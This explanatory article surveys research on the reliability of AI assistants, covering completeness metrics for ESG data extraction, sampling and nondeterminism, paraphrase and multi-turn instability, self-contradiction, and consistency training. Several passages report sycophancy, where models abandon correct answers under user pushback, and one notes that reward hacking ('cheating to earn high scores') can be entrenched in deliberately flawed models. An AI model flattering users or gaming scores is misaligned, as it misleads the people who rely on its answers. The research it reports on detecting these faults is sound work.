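Many companies use assistants to fill in databases. Counting the filled cells can be a misleading way to measure completeness, as Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026) show in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*. Their system searched each of 300 European sustainability reports for answers to 29 questions, for example about greenhouse gas emissions or the number of employees. They did this with each of 16 combinations of chunk size and number of chunks retrieved, for a total of 139,200 queries.

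Their first check rejects any reply that is empty, amounts to "NA", or contains a refusal such as "not specified". It also rejects replies of the wrong shape. One reply to a question about energy use explained that the company had reported its consumption in megawatt-hours, in line with the previous year. It reads like an answer, but it contains no number. The table shows what came back with two of the combinations:

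| Reply | 10 chunks of 256 tokens | 40 chunks of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 48.7% | 66.1% |
| Empty or "NA" | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| A form with "NA" in every field | 20.5% | 9.4% |
| Wrong shape | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Refusal in words | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A program that checks only for blanks and a bare "NA" would count about 80% of the replies in the first column and 84% in the second as answers. It would overstate completeness in both cases and hide most of the benefit of retrieving more text, which is 17 points by the stricter count.

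The stricter count wrongly rejects some answers. Kazemi and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the replies in the wrong format were legitimate answers in prose. The check would also reject "Total employees: 1,000 (2022 figures not specified for region X)" because of the words in brackets, although such cases were fewer than 2% of a sample of rejected replies.

Some questions ask for a form with several fields. A reply passes the first check whether it fills one field out of ten or all ten, so a second check measures the share of fields filled. With the best combination, 40 chunks of 2,048 tokens, 73.2% of replies passed the first check and 85.6% of form fields had a value.

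"Not available" can also be the right answer, because some reports don't contain the figure. Few companies, for example, publish the share of goods they buy locally. Kazemi and colleagues therefore assume that a report contains a figure if at least half of the 16 combinations produced one, and measure the share of those figures that each combination found. The best combination found 95.2% of them.

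That number is uncertain because several combinations can agree on a figure that isn't in the report. Kazemi and colleagues gave three smaller models passages from the original reports and had them check 15 cases in which the report supposedly contained the information. At least two models agreed in 12 cases, and in eight of those they agreed that the report did not contain it. The models were given only selected passages, so they may have missed some figures.

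The same models also checked 30 replies that had passed the first check. They agreed on 25, judging six correct, three partly correct, ten wrong and six impossible to confirm or refute from the passages. The sample is small, but it shows the danger of choosing a system by how few blanks it leaves. If a report doesn't give the number of workplace deaths, a system that makes up a zero gets a higher completeness score than one that answers "not available".

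## Why the same question gets different answers

An assistant may reply "not available" to a question about a report today and give a figure tomorrow, although the report hasn't changed. Asked about the lawyer's lease, it may answer on Monday that the landlord can cancel if the company gets a new owner, and on Tuesday that the landlord can't. The assistant is inconsistent if nothing relevant changed between the two answers, but if someone amended the lease, the second answer may be up to date.

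### Drawing the next token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in those proportions, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. A token with the score s has the probability

p = e^(s/T) / (sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens)

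Suppose the model is about to start its answer to the lawyer, and the only candidates are "Yes", with a score of 2, and "No", with a score of 1.

| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

One draw can decide the whole answer, because the model continues from what it has already written. After "No", it will probably give reasons why the landlord can't cancel. In an agent, one draw can change the first search query, and therefore every document the agent reads afterwards. Long answers also involve many draws. If each of 300 tokens has a 1% chance of differing from the most likely one, only about 5% of answers will use the most likely token every time. Most of these differences are harmless, such as "may" instead of "can".

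A lower temperature makes answers in short exchanges more consistent. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores across repeated runs of the same task. When GPT-4o received the whole task in one message, the gap was 17.8 points out of 100 at temperature 1 and 2.8 points at temperature 0.

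### Rounding on a busy server

At temperature 0 there should be no gap at all. One reason for it is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The second 4 disappears in the same way, so the result is 1,000.
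- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but the order of addition still matters.

The order in which numbers are added can change because of other users. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up a long sum depends on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from an AI company, identifies this as the main cause of variation at temperature 0. The calculations that produce an answer don't normally depend on the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work, which had been the usual explanation. An identical batch gives an identical result, but a user can't know what else will be in the batch.

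The rounding differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but each response continued from its own wording, and further differences followed.

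The fix makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. That is still about 60% longer, though Thinking Machines attributes much of the delay to code that nobody had yet optimized. Only whoever runs the server can apply the fix, so the lawyer would depend on the provider.

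Some services let users set a seed, a starting number that makes the random draws repeatable. Willison (2025) notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that people often ask why a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same response. The seed repeats the draws, but the probabilities can still shift slightly with the batch.

### The same question in other words

Two lawyers will rarely phrase a question the same way. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much phrasing affects a model's answers. They took questions from SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school math problems) and MATH-500 (harder math). A model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that were too similar to the original or changed its meaning. Thirteen models then answered every version, always choosing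 the highest-scoring token at each step so that random sampling couldn't cause the differences.

For each question, the researchers compared the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across all wordings. A flip occurs when one is right and the other isn't. They also counted how often a model was right on every wording, a demanding standard similar to pass^k, which requires success on all of k attempts. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

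| | Right on original wording | Right answers lost in the majority | Other answers corrected by the majority | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 5.8% | 13.5% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 84.6% |

The percentages in the two middle columns are of different totals. On SimpleQA, the majority lost 11.3% of the answers that had been right and corrected 7.2% of the rest. That is about four lost and four gained per 100 questions, so GPT-4.1's overall score hardly moved, from 38.3% to 38.4%. A company that checks only the average would miss that about one answer in twelve had changed between right and not right. On MATH-500, the model had so few wrong answers to begin with that the 12.5% is a single question.

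Weaker models changed more. GPT-3.5 lost 41.5% of its right answers on SimpleQA, though it had few to lose.

Some of the instability may come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K paraphrases they reviewed. If the other 7.6% changed the question's meaning, roughly half the questions would have at least one faulty version, given about eight paraphrases per question. That could explain much of the drop from 94.0% to 70.0%. The flip rates are more reliable, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second checker, the share of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4.1's original and majority answers differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%.

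None of the tested models is from 2026. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were generally more consistent, so the newest models are probably more consistent too, at least in math. Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. For Qwen3-32B, it reduced the share of questions with a different majority answer from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. Models can use reasoning to correct a misreading, but not to produce an obscure fact they barely know.

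The tests also didn't include document search. In the lawyer's assistant, rewording a question can change both which passages the search returns and how the model reads them.

### One message or several

People often add details as they go along. The lawyer might first ask whether the landlord can cancel, then mention that the buyer is worth $80 million, and later that the tenant is a subsidiary. Laban and colleagues tested what happens when a task arrives in pieces like this. One of their examples is a math problem:

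1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's preparing for a fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving only 12 from each hour's work. But three hours looks correct after the fourth message, and a model that has already given that answer must later discard it.

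The researchers split 600 tasks this way, including programming, database queries and summaries. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. All 15 models did worse than when they got the full task at once, with an average drop of 39%. When the same pieces arrived as a bullet list in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

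Most of the drop came from unreliability. The models' good runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick with it. The two reasoning models in the test did no better, perhaps because their replies were longer and contained more assumptions.

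Setting the temperature to 0 helped much less here than with a single message. GPT-4o's gap fell from 41.0 points to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 49.8 to 51.0. A small difference in an early reply can affect all the replies that follow.

The effect persists in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team ran the test again, the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison at temperature 0 with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, and the models that did best with the full task in one message did not necessarily lose the least.

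They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss. They replaced all the replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, so earlier replies seem to explain a small part of the loss. But in some conversations, a single reply made a big difference. Replacing one reply improved the result in 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of these improvements are probably luck. A comparison with unedited reruns of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, suggests that not all of them are.

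Searching documents doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a drop with every retrieval method it tested. Adding the user's earlier messages to the search query helped with six of the seven methods, probably because a last message such as "and the tenant is a subsidiary" is a poor query by itself.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third. Follow-up questions may be harder, however, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the conversation itself.

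A user can avoid most of the loss by putting all the details into one message. If a conversation has already gone wrong, Laban's team recommends having the model summarize all the requests so far and pasting the summary into a new chat. The summary is worth checking for missing conditions first. Repeating the details within the old conversation works less well. When the simulated user restated everything at the end, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the full task in one message.

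### A different model under the same name

The provider may also have changed the assistant since the lawyer last used it. A company can replace the model, edit its hidden instructions or adjust how it searches without changing the product's name. Some services pass certain requests to another model, as when Claude Opus 5 answered questions that Fable 5.1 had refused.

An update that improves a model's average performance can still make some answers worse. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did worse than its predecessor on very long inputs. A law firm that had tested the older model on long contracts could not rely on those results after switching to the newer one.

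Developers can often request a dated version of a model, such as GPT-5.5-2026-04-23, which reduces the risk of an unannounced change until the provider retires that version. People who use chat products usually don't have this option, but they can keep a small set of questions with known answers and ask them again every few weeks. If several answers change at once, an update is a likely cause, though a single changed answer could result from sampling alone.

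### How often advice varies in practice

Asking current products the same real questions repeatedly helps show how these sources of variation add up. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected 270 requests for security advice that people had sent to chatbots. They put each one to five models ten times, using default settings, which included reasoning and web search for the commercial models.

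The researchers had judge models pick out the sentences in each response that addressed the main points of the question, because comparing whole responses would have counted every change of phrasing as a difference. For each pair of responses, another model then scored from 0 to 1 how far each set of sentences entailed the other. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and a question counted as consistently answered if the average score across them was above 0.5.

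| | Consistently answered | Average quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

The most consistent model also gave the worst advice, so a steady answer is no proof of a good one.

The threshold is also fairly low. Suppose eight of ten responses tell the user to install an update and two say not to. Of the 45 pairs of responses, 29 agree and 16 don't. If agreeing pairs score 0.9 and the others score 0, the average is 0.58, and the question counts as consistently answered even though one user in five gets the opposite advice. The 97.0% for GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't mean that 97% of its answers agree.

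The threshold can also hide omissions. In an example outside the 270 test questions, someone asked for the recommended file permissions in Linux, which determine who can read a file on a shared computer. Two responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same correct defaults and each scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, but only one added that private files need stricter settings. A user who got the other response might leave private files readable by everyone with an account on the machine.

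### Making answers steadier

The easiest remedy is to standardize whatever can be standardized, such as the temperature, the model version and the wording of routine questions. A law firm could give all its lawyers the same template for change-of-control questions, with blanks for the buyer's value and the date of the lease. This makes answers more repeatable, but not more accurate. If the model assigns a wrong answer a slightly higher probability than the right one, temperature 0 will produce the wrong answer nearly every time.

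Caching goes further by storing an answer and returning it when someone asks the same question again. Everyone then gets the same text with almost no computation, but if the first answer was wrong, they all get the wrong one. An amendment to the lease also makes the stored answer out of date, so the cache should store which documents an answer came from and discard the answer when any of them changes. A cache that also matches similar questions can return an answer about leases in Ohio to someone who asked about leases in Iowa.

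Majority voting means asking the model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. If each run independently has a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority of five runs is right 84% of the time. If each run has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more runs lowers that further. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right, but it makes the model's usual mistakes more consistent.

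The paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues gives some idea of the effect, although it took votes across different wordings of a question, not repeated runs. On SimpleQA, voting reduced GPT-4o's right answers from 19.8% to 16.3%, and 31.9% of the answers that had been right were lost. But its wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 18.1%, because the majority vote was more often to decline to answer. The lawyer might well prefer that, since "I don't know" at least prompts someone to check the lease.

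The researchers also had each model write its own paraphrases before giving a single answer. Six of seven models got more questions right, but GPT-3.5 improved only from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it mostly stopped saying that it didn't know.

Voting is a poor way to compile a list. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a particular contract, a majority vote across five runs will include it only 32% of the time, while a merged list from all five would include it 92% of the time. Long written answers may not produce a majority, since no two are the same.

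### When different answers are useful

Faghih and colleagues note that variation can be acceptable or even desirable in summaries and creative writing. The same is true of some legal work. A clause that protects the buyer can be written well in several ways, and three different drafts are more useful to the lawyer than three identical ones.

Variation can also show the lawyer which questions to check. If the assistant answers "yes" six times out of ten, the lease deserves a closer reading. At temperature 0 the same model would probably answer "yes" every time, and the lawyer couldn't tell that "no" was nearly as likely. A product could run important questions several times in the background and report the split with the answer. Ten matching answers would still be weak evidence that the answer is right, because all ten come from the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

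## How answers come to contradict each other

If the lawyer asks the assistant ten times whether the landlord can cancel, and it answers "yes" six times and "no" four times, at least four of the answers are wrong. Contradictions are therefore an easy way to find errors without opening the lease, provided that someone compares the answers.

### Where contradictions turn up

A single response can contradict itself. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, a response identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun*, a Chinese wine vessel, but then gives "bronze *ding*", a cauldron, as its final answer. The benchmark counts two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions and the response withdraws neither. A model's reasoning can also conflict with its answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang,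 Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that worked out a sum as 70 and then answered 777.

Answers to related questions can also conflict. Yang and colleagues cite a model that answered "yes" when asked whether one Indian film came out later than another, and "yes" again when the two films were swapped. Either answer looks fine on its own, so the contradiction is visible only to someone who sees both.

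An assistant can also contradict itself during a conversation. It tells the lawyer that the landlord can cancel. The lawyer replies, "I don't think that clause applies here," and the assistant agrees that the landlord can't cancel. One of its two answers is wrong, possibly the first.

Finally, an assistant can import a contradiction from its sources. Suppose the 2019 lease requires six months' notice and a 2024 amendment changes this to nine. A long summary might give six months in the section on termination and nine in the timeline, with a genuine citation for each. An answer that reports both periods with their dates doesn't contradict itself, because the claims apply to different times. If the assistant gives only the six months, the answer is consistent but wrong, and the lawyer has no sign that the sources disagree. Keeping each document's date and status attached to its passages makes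 the model more likely to handle the conflict correctly.

### Loops in simple facts

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave 12 models easy comparisons, such as which of two people or works came first and where two American cities lie relative to each other. For each answer about dates, they drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be placed in a row with every arrow pointing forward. But if a model answers that lease A is older than B, B is older than C, and C is older than A, the arrows form a loop, and at least one arrow will point backward however the leases are ordered.

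The inconsistency score is the number of backward arrows divided by the number of pairs, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N items. The three leases score 1/3, or 33%. GPT-4o scored 4.2% on books and films, or eight backward arrows among the 190 pairs that 20 items form. The order with the fewest backward arrows is very hard to compute, so the researchers ranked items by their number of incoming arrows instead, which can make the score somewhat too high. For cities, they scored the east-west and north-south directions separately.

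| Inconsistency | Books and films | Ancient figures | Recent figures | US cities, east-west | US cities, north-south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |

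If a model always answered "before", whichever item the question named first, every pair would have arrows in both directions and the model would score 100%. Scores well above 50% probably reflect this kind of error.

Lin and colleagues attribute many of the east-west errors to negative longitudes, such as when comparing −82° with −91°. A model that always got this backward would produce a mirror image of the map with no contradictions, so the mistakes must have been inconsistent.

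In other tests, the prompt contained all the necessary facts, and the score was the error rate. When the prompt described a long chain of objects, giving each one's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o got 72.7% of the east-west relations wrong and DeepSeek-R1 got 26.7% wrong. In a family tree of 11 people, most errors involved in-laws or gender. DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. Lin and colleagues suspect that predicting text in one direction makes full consistency inherently difficult. That can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini also writes one token at a time and made no east-west errors on the chain.

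### Newer models and rewritten questions

Nobody seems to have repeated these exact tests on 2026 models. The closest follow-up is *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), which uses 350 basic questions and four logical variations of each. In one basic question, the model is told that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, then asked whether the ground is wet. One variation replaces the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining), which should leave the answer unchanged. In another, the model is asked whether the ground is *not* wet, so the answer should change to "no".

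| | Basic question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |

The second column is lower partly because five questions give a model five chances to make a mistake. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it would get all five right 86% of the time. But GPT-5.4's errors also varied by type of question. It got every version right in all the sets about multi-step inference and in only half of the sets with stacked negations, such as "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?"

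High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score on stacked negations from 50% to 94%. But its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. Its overall score stayed at 86.6%.

Models also mishandle negation outside logic puzzles. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and "Paris" again when asked for a city that isn't the capital of France, one answer must be wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that models, including commercial ones, changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when a question was negated in this way.

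### When the user disagrees

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models abandon a correct answer. For each of 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions, a model first wrote arguments for the wrong options. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, it received one of those arguments and answered again. The prompt with the argument contained no phrases like "I think you're wrong", so the test measures the effect of the argument more than any social pressure. In a second version, the researchers also told the model that it had written the argument itself.

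| Correct answers abandoned | Argument without a named author | Argument attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |

Ten-sentence arguments were on average barely more effective than single sentences. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, so the figures may be too high for products that reason before they answer.

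Pushback can also correct a wrong answer, but *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that it did more harm than good. Under pushback, the two models dropped 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and replaced only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers with right ones. At these rates, a model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 would lose about 25 and gain about 5.

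Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On short moral dilemmas, it made a large difference whether the user stated the opposite opinion or merely questioned the answer, and models' ranking under one kind of pushback barely predicted their ranking under the other. A stated opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points, but mild questioning raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a stated opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and mild questioning by 21.7. Claude Opus 5's rate barely changed.

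The dilemmas have no official answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting a wrong answer or giving up a right one. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote out the calculation again, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A changed answer that comes with no new reasoning therefore deserves little trust, and a lawyer who doubts an answer would do better to ask the assistant to go through the clause again than to suggest what the answer should be.

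### Why training permits contradictions

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at MIT, traces these failures to a common cause. Developers train models either to reproduce example responses or to earn high scores, and both methods treat each response separately, without comparing it with how the model would answer a related question.

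Suppose a grader who hasn't read the lease scores answers from 0 to 1 for being clear and well argued. The model answers "yes" when a user asks neutrally whether the landlord can cancel, and "no" when a user doubts that the landlord can. Each answer scores 0.8, so the total is 1.6, the same as two matching answers would get. The grader might prefer the "no", because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

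Pres and colleagues propose adding a consistency function, φ, which looks at both answers together. It is 0 if they fit together and −1 if they don't, and a weight λ sets how much this matters:

total = scores of the individual answers + λ × φ

With λ = 0.5, the contradictory pair now gets 1.1, while the matching pair still gets 1.6. Developers can instead make consistency a strict requirement, or keep only the model's consistent answers and train it on those.

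Each rule specifies how two questions are related and how their answers must be related. For sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, the questions have the same meaning but reveal different user opinions, and the answers must also have the same meaning. For the two films, the questions are opposites, so the answers must be opposites too. The same method can cover new information. If a model is told that an amendment deleted a clause, its answers about everything that depended on the clause should also change.

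A grader who knew the right answer would mark down the wrong "no" even without a consistency rule. Ordinary training could therefore make a model consistent, given enough correct grades on related questions. Pres and colleagues accept that this is possible, but point out that developers have already used most of the easily available data and models still contradict themselves. They also argue that judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing the right one, so models could do much of the checking.

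A model could avoid contradictions by giving vague answers, so the proposal keeps the ordinary scores for helpfulness and accuracy. The model could also become too rigid and refuse to change an answer when the user supplies a relevant fact.

### Training against sycophancy

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two forms of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In the simpler form, the model first answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. The researchers then add a misleading opinion ("I like answer A", where A is 5) and train the model to give its original answer. The other form makes the model's internal calculations more alike with and without the added opinion. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering scores on ordinary exam questions.

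But users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small open models with four such methods, then tested them with correct and wrong suggestions. The models became about equally resistant to both. This is partly because the simpler form of training uses the model's own answer as the target. The user's suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but Gemma-2-2B's own answer was different in 144 of them. In those cases, the training taught Gemma to reject a correct suggestion in favor of its own mistake.

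The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. During training, it always came before the question. In tests that kept it there, every method removed at least 80% of the harmful influence. When the suggestion came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%.

Consistency training can make sycophancy worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports tests of seven methods on models deliberately given various flaws. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs and mostly increased in the others. Two other flaws, including cheating to earn high scores, usually became rarer. The researchers suggest that consistency training tends to remove inconsistent behavior and strengthen behavior that is already stable. The models that Irpan's team improved may have had better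 answers to fall back on, whereas Africa and Mani's sycophantic models had learned to confirm whatever answer the user gave.

### Checking answers against each other

Other methods can catch contradictions after the model has written its answers. Entailment models, which judge whether one statement implies another, can flag pairs of statements that contradict each other. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral advice, uses a more formal method in which software and human annotators translate a model's answers to three related questions into statements of logic, then compare the three sets in pairs.

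Checking statements two at a time can miss a contradiction among three. Any two of "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and "C is older than A" can be true together, but all three can't. Models' preferences can form the same kind of loop, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. According to *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested models as judges of long answers, GPT-4o's preferences formed a loop in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more of these conflicts than random variation around a single ranking would produce. Averaging many runs would therefore not remove them all.

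Another check uses negation. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) gives a model a set of premises and asks, in separate prompts, whether a conclusion follows from them and whether its opposite does. Two "yes" answers contradict each other unless the premises themselves conflict. Two "no" answers are consistent, because the premises may not settle the matter. The test uses opposites from its dataset because a program that simply inserts "not" can change a sentence's meaning in unintended ways.

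For probabilities, the rule is that an event and its negation must add up to one:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the landlord can cancel at 80%, and in a separate chat puts the chance that the landlord can't cancel at 40%. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so at least one estimate is wrong. We can't tell which from the total alone, because 80% and 20% would add up correctly, and so would 60% and 40%.

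Huang and Zhang applied this rule to their moral dilemmas, asking whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. The shares of "yes" answers to the two questions should add up to 100%. Without pushback, every model's total was within 6.6 points of that. When the user stated a firm opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6's total fell by 26.4 points, so the pressure made it more likely to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. Researchers who ask only one version of the question could mistake this tendency for a change of opinion.

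Software can also enforce such rules while the model answers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that labels statements true, false or unknown and links each statement to its negation, so that if one is true, the other must be false. Combined with extra questions to settle doubtful cases, this improved both models tested, mainly by replacing "unknown" with a definite answer. The system can't detect when the true and false labels are swapped, because the pair is still consistent.

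### What agreement is worth

Suppose the lawyer asks whether the landlord can cancel and, in a new chat, whether the landlord is barred from canceling. Each answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, both answers are right 64% of the time, they contradict each other 32% of the time, and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94%. But if every error comes from misreading the same clause, the answers are always right or wrong together, so they never conflict and the chance that they are right remains 80%.

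Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested how informative agreement between answers is in practice. They put a neutral sentence before a question. For example, they said that an artist might release an EP (a short record) in any year of their career, then asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The sentence gives no hint, so a well-supported answer shouldn't change. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the mix of answers shifted. Their score, cross-contextual consistency (C3), is 1 minus this shift on a scale from 0 to 1.

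The table shows how well three measures separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. Each figure is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | C3 | Agreement across repeated runs | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple math (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
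| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| High school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

C3 did much better than asking models how confident they were, but only slightly better than repeating the question. Under its definition, an unsure model could also get a high score, because a model that gives each of two answers half the time, with or without the extra sentence, shows no shift.

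The figure for statistics is low for a different reason. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models' answers were, on average, wrong but very stable, and they suspect that many models share the same misconceptions. A user who checks such an answer with another company's model may get the same error.

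## Measuring whether an assistant can be depended on

A single request to the lawyer's assistant can take dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. The lawyer will also use the assistant again tomorrow, so one good result doesn't show that it is dependable.

### How small errors add up

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all succeed is p^n.

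| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |

The same formula applies to lists. If the assistant has a 95% chance of spotting each of the twelve contracts, its list is complete only 54% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent, and a shared cause can make a long chain of steps more likely to succeed than the formula suggests. Suppose one folder in twenty is badly scanned, and the assistant misreads every page in those folders but no others. A random page still has a 95% chance of being read correctly, but the chance of reading 20 pages from one folder correctly is also 95%, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent.

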